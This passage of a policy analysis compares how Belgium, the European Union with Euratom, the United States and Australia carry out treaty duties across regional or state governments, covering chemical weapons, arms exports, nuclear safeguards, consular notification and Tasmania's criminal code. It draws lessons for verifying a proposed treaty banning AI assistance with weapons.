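Belgium ratified the convention in January 1997, according to the OPCW's *Kingdom of Belgium*, and the convention entered into force that April. The federal cabinet did not approve a draft cooperation agreement until July 2006, as news.belgium.be's *Verbod op chemische wapens* (2006) records. The four governments signed the agreement in March 2007, and the official gazette published the federal law approving it in April 2009. Wallonia has handled companies' declarations since January 2010, according to its business guide *Chemicals*.

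In its announcements, the government explained why it needed an agreement but not why it took ten years to sign one. Changes to the constitution probably contributed to the delay. In 2003 the federal parliament transferred most control of the arms trade to the regions, so the governments would have had to renegotiate the relevant parts of any earlier draft.

The agreement also had gaps. When the federal government introduced the amending bill in 2016, it acknowledged the OPCW secretariat's conclusion that Belgium was not meeting all its obligations. The agreement prohibited people from helping or encouraging others to carry out certain banned activities but set no penalty for doing so, a gap directly relevant to a weapons-assistance ban. It also set no penalty for illegally transferring the most dangerous chemicals and did not require companies to give notice before sending them abroad.

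The four governments signed an amendment in December 2015. Under it, a person who gives such help faces between one month and three years in prison, plus a fine. Wallonia's parliament approved it in July 2018 (Waals Parlement, *Decreet houdende instemming met het samenwerkingsakkoord van 17 december 2015*, 2018). Every parliament had to approve the amendment, so the penalty could not take effect until at least two and a half years after the governments signed it.

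A treaty partner could easily have missed this. The compendium lists Belgium among the countries that have reported comprehensive legislation, but Belgium's entry contains only the 2007 law, not the amendment. A government can honestly report that its law is complete and still overlook a missing penalty. The secretariat found the gap only because it had the agreement's text and could compare it with the convention's requirements.

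Flanders did not approve detailed rules for carrying out the agreement until April 2025. The rules set deadlines for companies and a procedure for fining those that fail to declare their activities. Flemish officials had already been doing most of this work, so the Flemish government expected to need no extra staff. Its legislation alone would have understated how active Flanders was. The delay still mattered because the amendment lets a region impose fines of €50 to €5,000 but leaves the procedure to the region. Flanders planned to send its new rules to the OPCW through the federal foreign ministry.

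### Arms exports and the Saudi licences

Belgium also divides its controls on conventional arms. In 2002 the federal government decided to let FN Herstal, a Walloon manufacturer, sell machine guns to Nepal during its civil war. The decision caused a political crisis, and a Flemish minister resigned. The following year the regions gained control over most imports, exports and transit of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The federal government kept responsibility for trade involving the army and police.

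The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires each party to assess whether a buyer might use exported weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. Belgium signed it in June 2013 and ratified it a year later, after the federal and regional parliaments had approved it. The regions' own arms-trade laws probably made ratification easier. Flanders and Wallonia had passed theirs in 2012, and Brussels in June 2013. Most of the implementing law was therefore in place before Belgium ratified, which was not the case with the chemical weapons treaty.

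The Arms Trade Treaty lets a country have several competent authorities, so Belgium does not breach it by having three regional licensing offices. The federal foreign ministry submits the country's annual report, but it depends on the regions for most of the licence data. The report has to cover arms exports and imports, but the treaty does not require a breakdown by region or a list of refusals.

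Flanders gives its own parliament more information. Its yearly report also covers refused licences, and the Vlaams Vredesinstituut, a peace research institute attached to the parliament, comments on the report, as in its *Advies bij het jaarlijkse verslag van de Vlaamse regering* (2024). Refusals are useful evidence because they show that officials sometimes turn business away. A federal government could easily attach such regional reports to its treaty report.

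Wallonia's arms exports to Saudi Arabia show that export figures can leave out a government's financial interest in sales and whether it licensed them lawfully. The region owns FN Herstal and also decides on the company's export licences. While Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen, human rights and peace groups challenged Walloon licences for exports there before the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court. The court suspended several licences in June 2018 and annulled a group of them a year later because the Walloon minister-president had not properly examined Saudi Arabia's conduct. Wallonia issued further licences, and the court suspended some of those in 2020.

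These rulings are good evidence that a court can enforce export rules against a region, even one with money at stake. They are also a reason not to treat a licence as proof that Wallonia had assessed the risks. A treaty partner would not have learned of the missing assessment from an annual report that counted the weapons, and an annulment cannot bring back weapons that a company has already shipped. The cases also depended on private groups learning of the licences and having the right to sue. If a state or region licensed AI models in secret under a weapons-assistance ban, perhaps nobody outside the government would know there was a decision to challenge.

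### A matrix with no place for regions

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. This is probably the closest existing duty to a weapons-assistance ban, although the resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

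A committee of the UN Security Council keeps a matrix for each country, a long table that its experts fill in from government reports and published laws. Each row covers a duty, such as banning people from making a weapon or helping someone else make one. The experts record, separately for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whether the country has a law, whether it has enforcement measures such as penalties, and where to find them. The committee describes the matrices as a reference tool and does not use them to grade compliance.

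Recording prohibitions and penalties separately is useful because it exposes gaps between them. If the experts had relied only on Belgium's 2007 cooperation agreement, the row on assistance with chemical weapons would have shown a prohibition without a matching penalty, which is the gap the OPCW found.

The form has no separate column for the laws of states or regions. The experts can cite a Flemish decree as the source of a rule, but one mark still stands for the whole country. For export licensing, Belgium's entry has to cover three regional systems and the federal exception for the army and police in the same boxes that France uses for a single national system. If Flanders and Brussels had a rule that Wallonia lacked, a mark in the box would hide the difference. EU law reduces this risk for dual-use goods because a single regulation sets most of the export rules and the regions mainly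 issue licences.

The treaty body for a weapons-assistance ban could copy the matrix but add a line for each state or region that has power over the subject. Each line should give the law, the responsible authority and the date someone last checked it. This would add only three lines for Belgium but could add 50 for the United States, although most of those would be empty for the supervision of developers.

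### Could other federations copy the agreement?

Belgium's cooperation agreement has clear advantages over separate regional laws. It applies the same prohibitions throughout the country, and no region can change them alone, whereas California's legislature can repeal SB 53 at any time. Treaty partners also have one government office to contact, even when a region holds the information they need.

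The main drawback is delay, because each region has to approve both the agreement and any amendment. This is a serious weakness for AI, since governments may need to change a compute threshold or the definition of a dangerous capability within months. They could reduce the delay by putting the prohibitions in the main agreement and the technical details in an annex that ministers can update. Belgian law already allows governments to conclude follow-up agreements without returning to their parliaments, if the main agreement provides for it.

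Article 169 of the Belgian constitution also lets federal institutions temporarily take over the role of a region that breaches an international obligation, but in general only after an international court has ruled against Belgium. The OPCW secretariat's finding was not a court judgment, so it would not have been enough. A treaty body's finding that a region had failed to supervise an AI developer would not be enough either, unless Belgium extended the power to cover such findings.

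Treaty partners could avoid a long gap after ratification by requiring federal countries to submit their implementing agreements when they join. Such a requirement would have revealed in 1997 that Belgium had none. But it would also give each region more influence over whether the country joined. In October 2016, objections from Wallonia, which has fewer than four million people, delayed the signing of an EU-Canada trade agreement by about two weeks.

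American law has a model for involving states without letting one of them delay the whole system. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can sign agreements that let individual states regulate certain radioactive materials. It reviews their programmes, can take the power back if a state performs badly, and regulates those materials itself in states that have not signed. Congress could let California supervise AI developers on similar terms and require it to send its findings to the federal government. Developers in any state that refused to sign would remain under federal supervision.

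## Euratom safeguards: a regional inspectorate beside an international one

Belgium depends on its regions for much of its chemical weapons reporting, but for nuclear material it depends on a body above the national government, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Euratom began work in 1958 with the power to check that companies in its member countries do not divert uranium and plutonium from their declared uses.

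The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, added a second set of inspectors. Every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Euratom's members wanted Euratom to keep inspecting, but other governments were unwilling to rely on its inspections alone.

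### Allies inspecting allies

The dispute began before the treaty. In 1958 the United States agreed to help Euratom build reactors and to let Euratom inspect them itself, because the Eisenhower administration wanted to encourage European unity. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, protested that other regions would demand the same right, but he could not change the decision.

The first American draft of the NPT, in 1965, would have accepted safeguards from the IAEA or an equivalent body, which in practice meant Euratom. The Soviet Union called this self-monitoring, according to Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), a history by one of the Soviet negotiators. William Foster, the chief US negotiator, told President Johnson that Euratom's methods were promising but that Moscow would not accept American allies inspecting one another. Secretary of State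 Dean Rusk said publicly that he trusted Euratom's inspections but did not know how to convince 120 other countries, some of which might form little groups to inspect themselves.

Quester (1972), in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, thought the Soviet position was partly propaganda against West Germany but not unreasonable. All of Euratom's members belonged to NATO, and Americans would hardly have welcomed an inspectorate made up only of Warsaw Pact countries.

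Euratom's defenders replied that its system was proven and did not get in the way of industry. Its members also had reasons to watch each other. Timerbaev recalls that Moscow expected France, Belgium and the Netherlands to want controls on West Germany, since none of them wanted a German bomb. There was also a legal difficulty. According to a State Department account, Foster told the Soviets that Euratom owned all the fissionable material for peaceful purposes in its member countries. At four sites, even national officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect. The Wilson Center's introduction to *Defence And Oversea Policy Committee* (1968) explains that governments also feared IAEA inspectors from the nuclear powers would spy on their industries.

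These were good reasons to keep Euratom, but they left Rusk's question unanswered, because an inspectorate can be honest and competent even if distrustful outsiders have no way to confirm it.

The negotiators found a compromise in 1967. Timerbaev suggested that countries could conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", an idea his delegation took from a Latin American treaty. This allowed Euratom to take part, but only through an agreement with the IAEA. The wording did not specify how much checking the IAEA would do itself.

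### Who counts and who checks

The agreement that settled this took seven rounds of talks between November 1971 and July 1972, according to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, and it entered into force in February 1977. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. The original parties were Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Euratom and the IAEA. France and Britain were also members of Euratom, but they had nuclear weapons and stayed outside this agreement.

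| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Reporting material from each plant | Plant operator, to Euratom |
| Keeping central accounts and sending monthly reports to the IAEA | Euratom |
| Examining plant designs | Euratom and the IAEA together |
| Routine inspections | Euratom, with IAEA inspectors at some of them |
| Verifying Euratom's findings | IAEA |
| Visas and legal immunities for IAEA inspectors | Member state |

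The accounts work much like a shop's stock records. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. Its books should show 510 kg at the end of the year. If a physical count finds 509 kg, 1 kg is "material unaccounted for". That difference may be only measurement error if the measurements could be wrong by 3 kg, but if they are accurate to 100 g, someone has to explain it. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each part of a plant consists of the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

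Under Article 3, the IAEA must verify Euratom's findings, and its work must include "independent measurements and observations". Fischer, an IAEA official, describes a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. When Euratom takes samples from a plant to check the operator's figures, the IAEA takes duplicates of some of them and analyses them itself. If the duplicates are selected at random, the same set tests both the operator and Euratom.

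Under the protocol attached to the agreement, IAEA inspectors were to work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that was enough. They could do more if an unforeseen need was "essential and urgent". Euratom had to send the IAEA a report on any inspection the IAEA did not attend.

The agreement also limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may do. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30√E person-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. Quadrupling the kilograms only doubles the maximum, from 600 person-days at 400 kg to 1,200 at 1,600 kg. The limit for such a plant is never below 450 person-days, compared with 50 for an ordinary reactor.

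Within these limits, the IAEA does less if Euratom does its work well. The criteria include how promptly Euratom reports, whether its figures agree with the IAEA's measurements, and how independent its safeguards are from the companies that run the plants. The agreed estimates of IAEA effort at each plant hold only while Euratom sends its reports and carries out its share of the inspections. If it stops, a joint committee must meet as soon as possible and may propose new estimates.

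Under Article 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof that someone is building a bomb. The Board must first give Euratom or the country concerned a reasonable chance to reassure it.

Cole's prediction about copies was partly right. Countries that belonged to no regional group wanted the same treatment as Euratom's members, according to an IAEA account of the safeguards talks. Japan obtained a similar protocol in 1977, although its inspectorate was purely national. The IAEA could grant the protocol without taking Japan's word because it kept the right to take its own measurements.

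### Fewer inspections after 1992

By 1990 the two inspectorates were duplicating much of each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimate in *Safeguards in the European Union* that together they probably took more than 600 samples a year, when about half would have been enough. The inspectorates were also developing separate video surveillance systems. In April 1992 they agreed on a New Partnership Approach, under which IAEA inspectors stopped watching Euratom inspectors do a job that one person could do.

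The new rule was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each organisation could still draw its own conclusion. At an ordinary reactor, for instance, an inspector from either Euratom or the IAEA could carry out the three quarterly visits between annual inventories. Both organisations then reviewed the surveillance recordings in Luxembourg. Tamper-indicating equipment meant the IAEA did not have to rely on a Euratom inspector's honesty.

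| Site | IAEA person-days a year before | Under the new approach |
|---|---|---|
| Plant making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel | 650 | 330 |
| Another plant making mixed fuel | About 410 | 290 |
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| All sites under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The total fell by 60%, but only partly because of the new approach. Two large plants had closed, and the first plant in the table was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the IAEA, and their figures measure inspection effort rather than the chance of detecting cheating. The reduction let the agency send inspectors elsewhere, including the former Soviet Union.

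Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told its board in June 1992 that its members would probably accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but would not let the agency delegate its tasks. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. Blix's distinction between partnership and delegation is a more practical answer to the objection that Euratom amounts to self-inspection than any argument about whether Euratom is trustworthy.

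### What the accounts leave out

An accounting system can miss material that nobody has entered. Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had pursued a nuclear weapon at declared and undeclared sites. According to the Acronym Institute, Iraq might have produced one in late 1993.

The IAEA responded with a model additional protocol, which gives it more information and wider access. Thirteen EU countries without nuclear weapons signed a version with Euratom and the IAEA in 1998 (Euratom, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, 1999). That version entered into force in April 2004.

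This protocol divides the reporting according to who is likely to have the information. Euratom reports on uranium mines and on certain stocks outside the normal accounts. The member states report on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, on factories that make specialised equipment, on exports of that equipment and on their long-term plans. Both contribute to descriptions of nuclear sites. A government may ask the European Commission to carry out some of its duties, but it must tell the other parties, so the IAEA still knows whom to ask when information is missing.

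More information can also mean fewer visits. According to the IAEA, when it and the EU announced a lighter system for EU countries, its head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, said the agency could use less prescriptive measures once it was confident enough that a country's activities were peaceful.

Argentina and Brazil have a smaller version of the European arrangement. In 1991 the two former nuclear rivals created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement much like Euratom's, although neither country had yet joined the NPT. Cross-inspection makes self-inspection less of a worry as long as each country wants to know what the other is doing. It would protect less well if both had something to hide, so the IAEA also does its own checks.

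### Applying the model to AI

A weapons-assistance ban could use the same two layers. The AI Office, which can already demand documents and evaluate models, might supervise European developers, while the treaty body checked a sample of the office's work. If the office had asked a model 1,000 questions to test whether it would help with a nerve agent, the treaty body could choose 50 at random, ask the same version of the model and grade the answers itself. In the United States, California or a federal agency could fill Euratom's role if it had the staff and the legal powers.

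The treaty could also copy Euratom's conditional limits on inspections. A regional supervisor would face fewer inspections if it sent full reports and its results matched the treaty body's, but it would lose that advantage if the reports stopped. Euratom's test of independence from operators would also be useful, because Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors. An audit there should therefore reduce the treaty body's own work less than an inspection by public officials would.

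Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises. The IAEA does not take the documents away, but they must remain available for it to examine again. A treaty body could use the same procedure to read an account of how an AI model helped with a pathogen.

The measurements are much harder to copy for AI. Plutonium can be weighed, and two laboratories that analyse the same sample should get nearly the same answer. Deciding whether an AI developer has complied is mostly a judgment based on documents and tests. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may answer the next one if the user words it differently. The treaty body could confirm that the AI Office had graded the answers fairly and still not know how much dangerous help the model could give.

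A stolen model also leaves no shortage. If a thief takes 5 kg of plutonium, the plant has 5 kg less, but a thief who copies a model leaves the developer with the original. A developer can change a model's safeguards the day after a test, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that customers were using the version they tested, such as a digital fingerprint of its files. They would have to repeat the test after significant changes.

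Computing power is the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare the number of operations a developer reports with the number those chips could have performed. This might expose an undeclared training run, but it would miss one in an undeclared data centre, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's hidden sites. Even accurate figures would show only how much computing went into a model, and a very large model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a smaller one without them.

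Regional supervision is also much less established for AI. Euratom had been inspecting plants for more than a decade when the IAEA agreed to rely on its work, whereas the AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. A treaty body would have to do more of the testing itself at first and hand work over as regional supervisors proved reliable. It would also need an equivalent of Article 19, so that it could report a developer's refusal to provide a model for testing, or a state's refusal to share the results, to the treaty's parties as a failure of verification. No one would first have to prove that the model had helped to build a weapon.

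## When a state breaks the nation's treaty: consular notification and Tasmania

If a treaty body reports that a state refuses to share what it knows about an AI developer, the national government has to get the state to cooperate. The United States and Australia have both faced international findings that a state had put the country in breach of a treaty. The US government mostly asked its states to comply, while Australia's federal parliament passed a law to override Tasmania.

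The American cases concern the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969. Under Article 36, officers who arrest a foreigner must tell him "without delay" that he can have his consulate informed. The consulate may then find him a lawyer or help him gather evidence. State and local police make most arrests in the United States, so the country's compliance depends on thousands of forces that the federal government does not run.

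The first of these disputes to reach the International Court of Justice came from Virginia, where officials had not told Angel Breard, a Paraguayan, of this right. Vázquez recounts in *Breard, Printz, and the Treaty Power* that the state executed Breard in 1998 despite an order from the court and a request from the US secretary of state.

### Arizona and the LaGrand brothers

Karl and Walter LaGrand were German citizens who had spent most of their lives in the United States, according to *International Court of Justice Rules in Favor of Germany*. Arizona police arrested them in 1982 over a bank robbery in which the manager died, and did not tell them they could contact the German consulate. Arizona long claimed not to have known they were German. At a clemency hearing on 23 February 1999, the day before Arizona executed Karl, the state's attorney admitted that the authorities had known since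 1982.

Germany sued on the evening of 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date. The International Court of Justice issued its order, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), the next day without a hearing. It told the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution until it had decided the case. It also said that the governor of Arizona had a duty to act in line with the country's international undertakings. The governor had already rejected her clemency board's advice to postpone the execution, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

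The United States later argued that time had been very short and that it was "a federal republic of divided powers". The International Court of Justice (2001) accepted the first point and said that its order had not required the United States to use powers it did not have. It still found a breach, by thirteen votes to two. The State Department had sent the governor the order without comment, not even a plea for a temporary stay. The solicitor general, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, had told the justices that such orders were not binding. Both the Supreme Court and the governor had refused a short delay.

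Three of those four decisions were federal, so the division of powers explains only part of the failure. A treaty partner should be sceptical of a national government that blames a state without showing what the national government itself did.

The court also objected to procedural default, a rule that stops prisoners from raising claims they should have made earlier. The brothers had not raised Article 36 in Arizona's courts, so the federal courts refused to consider it. If police failed to inform another German who then received a severe sentence, the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, by whatever means it chose.

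### Texas and the Avena judgment

Mexico brought a much larger case. In March 2004, in *Avena*, the International Court of Justice found that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexicans about their consular rights. State courts had sentenced all 51 to death. The international court held that American courts had to review the cases and that clemency hearings were not enough. Oklahoma's governor commuted one of the death sentences that May. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston.

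President George W. Bush issued a memorandum on 28 February 2005 saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later, the United States withdrew from the convention's Optional Protocol, which let other parties take consular disputes to the court. The United States had used the protocol against Iran after the 1979 seizure of the US embassy. After withdrawing, it still had to inform arrested foreigners of their consular rights, but other countries could no longer use the protocol to obtain a binding ruling against it, as Germany and Mexico had.

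Texas held that neither the *Avena* judgment nor the memorandum overrode its limits on repeated appeals, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, six to three, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Ted Cruz, who later tried to bar state AI laws as a senator, argued the case for Texas. Twenty-eight other states, including California, joined a brief supporting Texas. They were defending state power over criminal procedure, so the brief is weak evidence of whether they would cooperate with an AI treaty.

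Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the Court could not enforce the judgment, but he urged Texas to comply voluntarily. He thought Texas had a greater duty to comply because its own failure to notify Medellín had caused the dispute (Garcia 2008, *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?*).

That summer Mexico asked the International Court of Justice to interpret the *Avena* judgment, which Mexico could still do despite the American withdrawal. In July the court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others. Members of Congress introduced a bill to give such prisoners a hearing, but neither chamber voted on it. The Supreme Court refused to delay the execution, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008. In January 2009 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken its July order.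 By the end of 2018, Texas had executed five more of the prisoners named in *Avena*.

### A promise without a statute

The obstacle in *Medellín* was that no federal statute made the *Avena* judgment enforceable in American courts. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a promise that the president and Congress would act, rather than an instruction to judges. The Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority also noted that nobody had identified a country whose courts treated the international court's judgments as automatically binding.

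Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought American courts could enforce the judgment without a new statute. He would have asked practical questions, such as whether the treaty gave judges a clear standard to apply. Garcia reports that Breyer listed 70 other treaties with similar clauses on disputes and warned that the ruling cast doubt on their effect in American courts.

Both sides agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally. The majority said that Congress could make the judgment enforceable by statute, but that the president could not do so alone. The majority limited the presidential power behind cases like *Garamendi* to a narrow practice of settling civil claims through agreements with other governments. If a president ordered California to send incident reports to a treaty body, the state would have a strong argument under *Medellín* for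 refusing until Congress legislated.

### Why Congress cannot simply order the police

The other obstacle is that Congress may not commandeer state governments or their officials, meaning it may not order them to run a federal programme, even if the task is small. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that made states take ownership of radioactive waste if they did not arrange for its disposal. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers.

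A federal requirement that local police tell foreign prisoners they can contact their consulates looks much like the one in *Printz*, where the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state and local officers to carry out a federal program. Vázquez points out that Virginia never made this argument in Breard's case, and the Court has not decided whether the *Printz* rule applies to treaties.

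Laurence Tribe and Gerald Neuman, both law professors, suggested that treaties are exempt from the ban on federal direction of state governments. The strongest support for this view is *Missouri v. Holland*, the migratory birds case. Treaties also usually regulate what governments do, so a very broad ban would threaten many of them. Curtis Bradley disagrees, and Louis Henkin thought that the ban presumably applied to treaties too. *Holland* concerned which subjects a treaty may cover, so a rule about how Washington treats state officials could still apply whatever the subject.

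Vázquez takes a middle position and would apply a narrow version of the rule to treaties, because the federal government has other ways to secure compliance. *New York* allowed Congress to pay states for their help, or to let them choose between regulating as Congress wished and having federal law displace their own. On his reading, Article 36 gives states a similar choice, because they can avoid the duty by not arresting foreigners. He admits that this reasoning would make the rule very easy to evade, since the handgun law in *Printz* could have survived with only small changes.

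The table applies these rules to a state agency that refuses to inspect an AI developer.

| What Congress might do | Is it constitutional? | If the state still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Order the agency to inspect | Almost certainly not under a statute alone; disputed under a treaty | The order may be unenforceable |
| Pay states that inspect | Yes, if the offer is not coercive | The state forgoes the money and nobody inspects |
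| Let the state inspect or have a federal agency take over | Yes | The federal agency inspects |
| Order the state to hand over its reports | Unsettled | The federal government must ask the developer |
| Make the developer answer to a federal agency | Yes | Federal supervision continues |

The fourth row is uncertain because *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states merely to supply information. The question also matters for consular rights, because if the federal government had to notify foreign prisoners itself, it would first need the states to report the arrests.

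Congress could have helped Medellín without violating the commandeering rule. State judges must apply valid federal law, so Congress could have required them to review his case. It could also have assigned the review to federal courts. Either remedy required only an ordinary statute, which Congress never passed.

### Booklets and pocket cards

In January 1998, the State Department published a booklet on how federal, state and local officers should handle the arrest of a foreigner. It also printed a reference card for officers to carry. By the time of the *LaGrand* judgment, the department had distributed over 60,000 booklets and 400,000 cards, started training programmes and created a permanent office for consular notification.

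Germany replied that "the distribution of leaflets" could not remedy violations that ended in executions. The International Court of Justice agreed that an apology was not enough in such cases. But it reasoned that no country could promise that its police would never fail again, and it unanimously accepted the programme as a general assurance that the United States would try not to repeat the breach.

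In *Avena*, Mexico said it had found at least 100 cases in the first half of 2003 in which American authorities had arrested Mexicans for serious felonies without telling them of their consular rights in time. The United States insisted that its efforts were producing results. The court was concerned that a substantial number of failures continued, but it found no proof of a general pattern and accepted the same assurance again.

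Neither government's figures measured compliance. The 400,000 cards show that Washington made an effort, but not that officers read them aloud. Mexico's 100 cases show that some officers did not, but the figure means little without the number of Mexicans arrested. A random sample of arrest records from each state would have been much better evidence. Bettauer concluded in 2014 that states frequently did not comply after *Medellín* left compliance to them.

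Some governments went further than training. In 1999, California wrote the duty to inform foreign prisoners of their consular rights into its penal code. Since 2014, the federal rules of criminal procedure have required judges to mention these rights at a defendant's first hearing, but only in federal cases.

A similar programme under a weapons-assistance ban might send guidance to state AI regulators and train their staff. The treaty body should ask what share of the incident reports filed with each state reached Washington, and how quickly, rather than how many officials attended the training.

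### Tasmania's criminal code

In the early 1990s, Tasmania's criminal code still punished sex between men, even between consenting adults in private. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee in December 1991, as soon as Australia allowed individuals to do so. He relied on the right to privacy in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The federal government did not defend the code. It conceded that the code interfered with Toonen's privacy, and it passed on Tasmania's arguments about public health and morality. In March 1994, the committee found in *Toonen v. Australia* that Australia had breached the covenant, although Tasmania had not enforced the challenged provisions for years. The committee thought Tasmania should repeal them, but Tasmania refused.

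The federal parliament responded that December with the Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act 1994. Under the act, no federal, state or territory law may arbitrarily interfere with the private sexual conduct of consenting adults. The Australian constitution gives the federal parliament power over "external affairs". In a 1983 case about stopping Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area, the High Court, the country's highest court, ruled that this power includes carrying out treaties. A valid federal law overrides an inconsistent state law.

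The act did not mention Tasmania's code, so someone still had to establish that the code was an arbitrary interference. Toonen and another campaigner, Rodney Croome, went to the High Court, where Tasmania argued that they had no case because nobody was prosecuting them. The court rejected that argument in February 1997, and Tasmania repealed the provisions that May, more than three years after the committee's finding. A federal statute that named the provisions might have avoided much of this delay.

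Both national governments were responsible for what their states did, but only the Australian government used its legal power to correct its state. It did so even though the committee's findings, unlike the judgments and orders of the International Court of Justice, are not formally binding.

The comparison makes Australia look somewhat better than it should, because its case was easier. Every other Australian state and territory had already legalised sex between men, and the national government agreed with Toonen. That government only had to override a law, whereas Article 36 requires police officers to act each time they arrest a foreigner. Helping convicted murderers in the United States was also politically far less attractive than overriding Tasmania's law was in Australia.

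Australia has also declined to use this power. In 2000, UN committees criticised mandatory sentencing laws in Western Australia and the Northern Territory, partly because of their effect on Aboriginal people. John Howard's government did not override the laws. Instead, it gave the Northern Territory money for programmes that kept young offenders out of court. These may have helped some offenders, but the laws stayed largely in place.

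The United States had also joined the covenant, but it never let individuals complain to the committee, so an American in Toonen's position could not have used the route that led to the Australian statute. Texas had a law much like Tasmania's until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2003 on constitutional grounds.

### Proof of power and proof of will

Before relying on a state's AI law, a treaty partner should ask the national government for proof that it has the power to correct the state. A general assurance that federal law is supreme is not enough, because *Medellín* showed that a president may lack a power that Congress has. The government should name the statute or constitutional provision it would use, the official or body that would act, and preferably a court ruling that upheld the power. Australia could have cited the dam case before Toonen complained. For frontier developers,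 the United States could cite Congress's power over interstate commerce, but until Congress passed a law, this would show only that Congress could act.

Evidence that a government will use such a power is harder to obtain. Its record helps, especially if it has overruled a state when doing so was unpopular, but governments change and past disputes may have been easier. A stronger commitment would be a federal law, passed before the country joins the treaty, that takes effect automatically when a state fails to do what the treaty requires. For example, if California had not inspected a developer by 31 December, a federal agency with the necessary staff and budget would take over on 1 January. Congress could still repeal the law, but it would not need to find a majority to act against the state in the middle of a dispute.

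The treaty could also borrow the phrase "all measures at its disposal" from the *LaGrand* order. When a treaty body found that a state had caused a breach, the national government would have 60 days to list every step it could legally take, say which it had taken and explain why it had not taken the others. In *LaGrand*, the list would have included asking the governor for a delay, which the State Department had time to do but did not.
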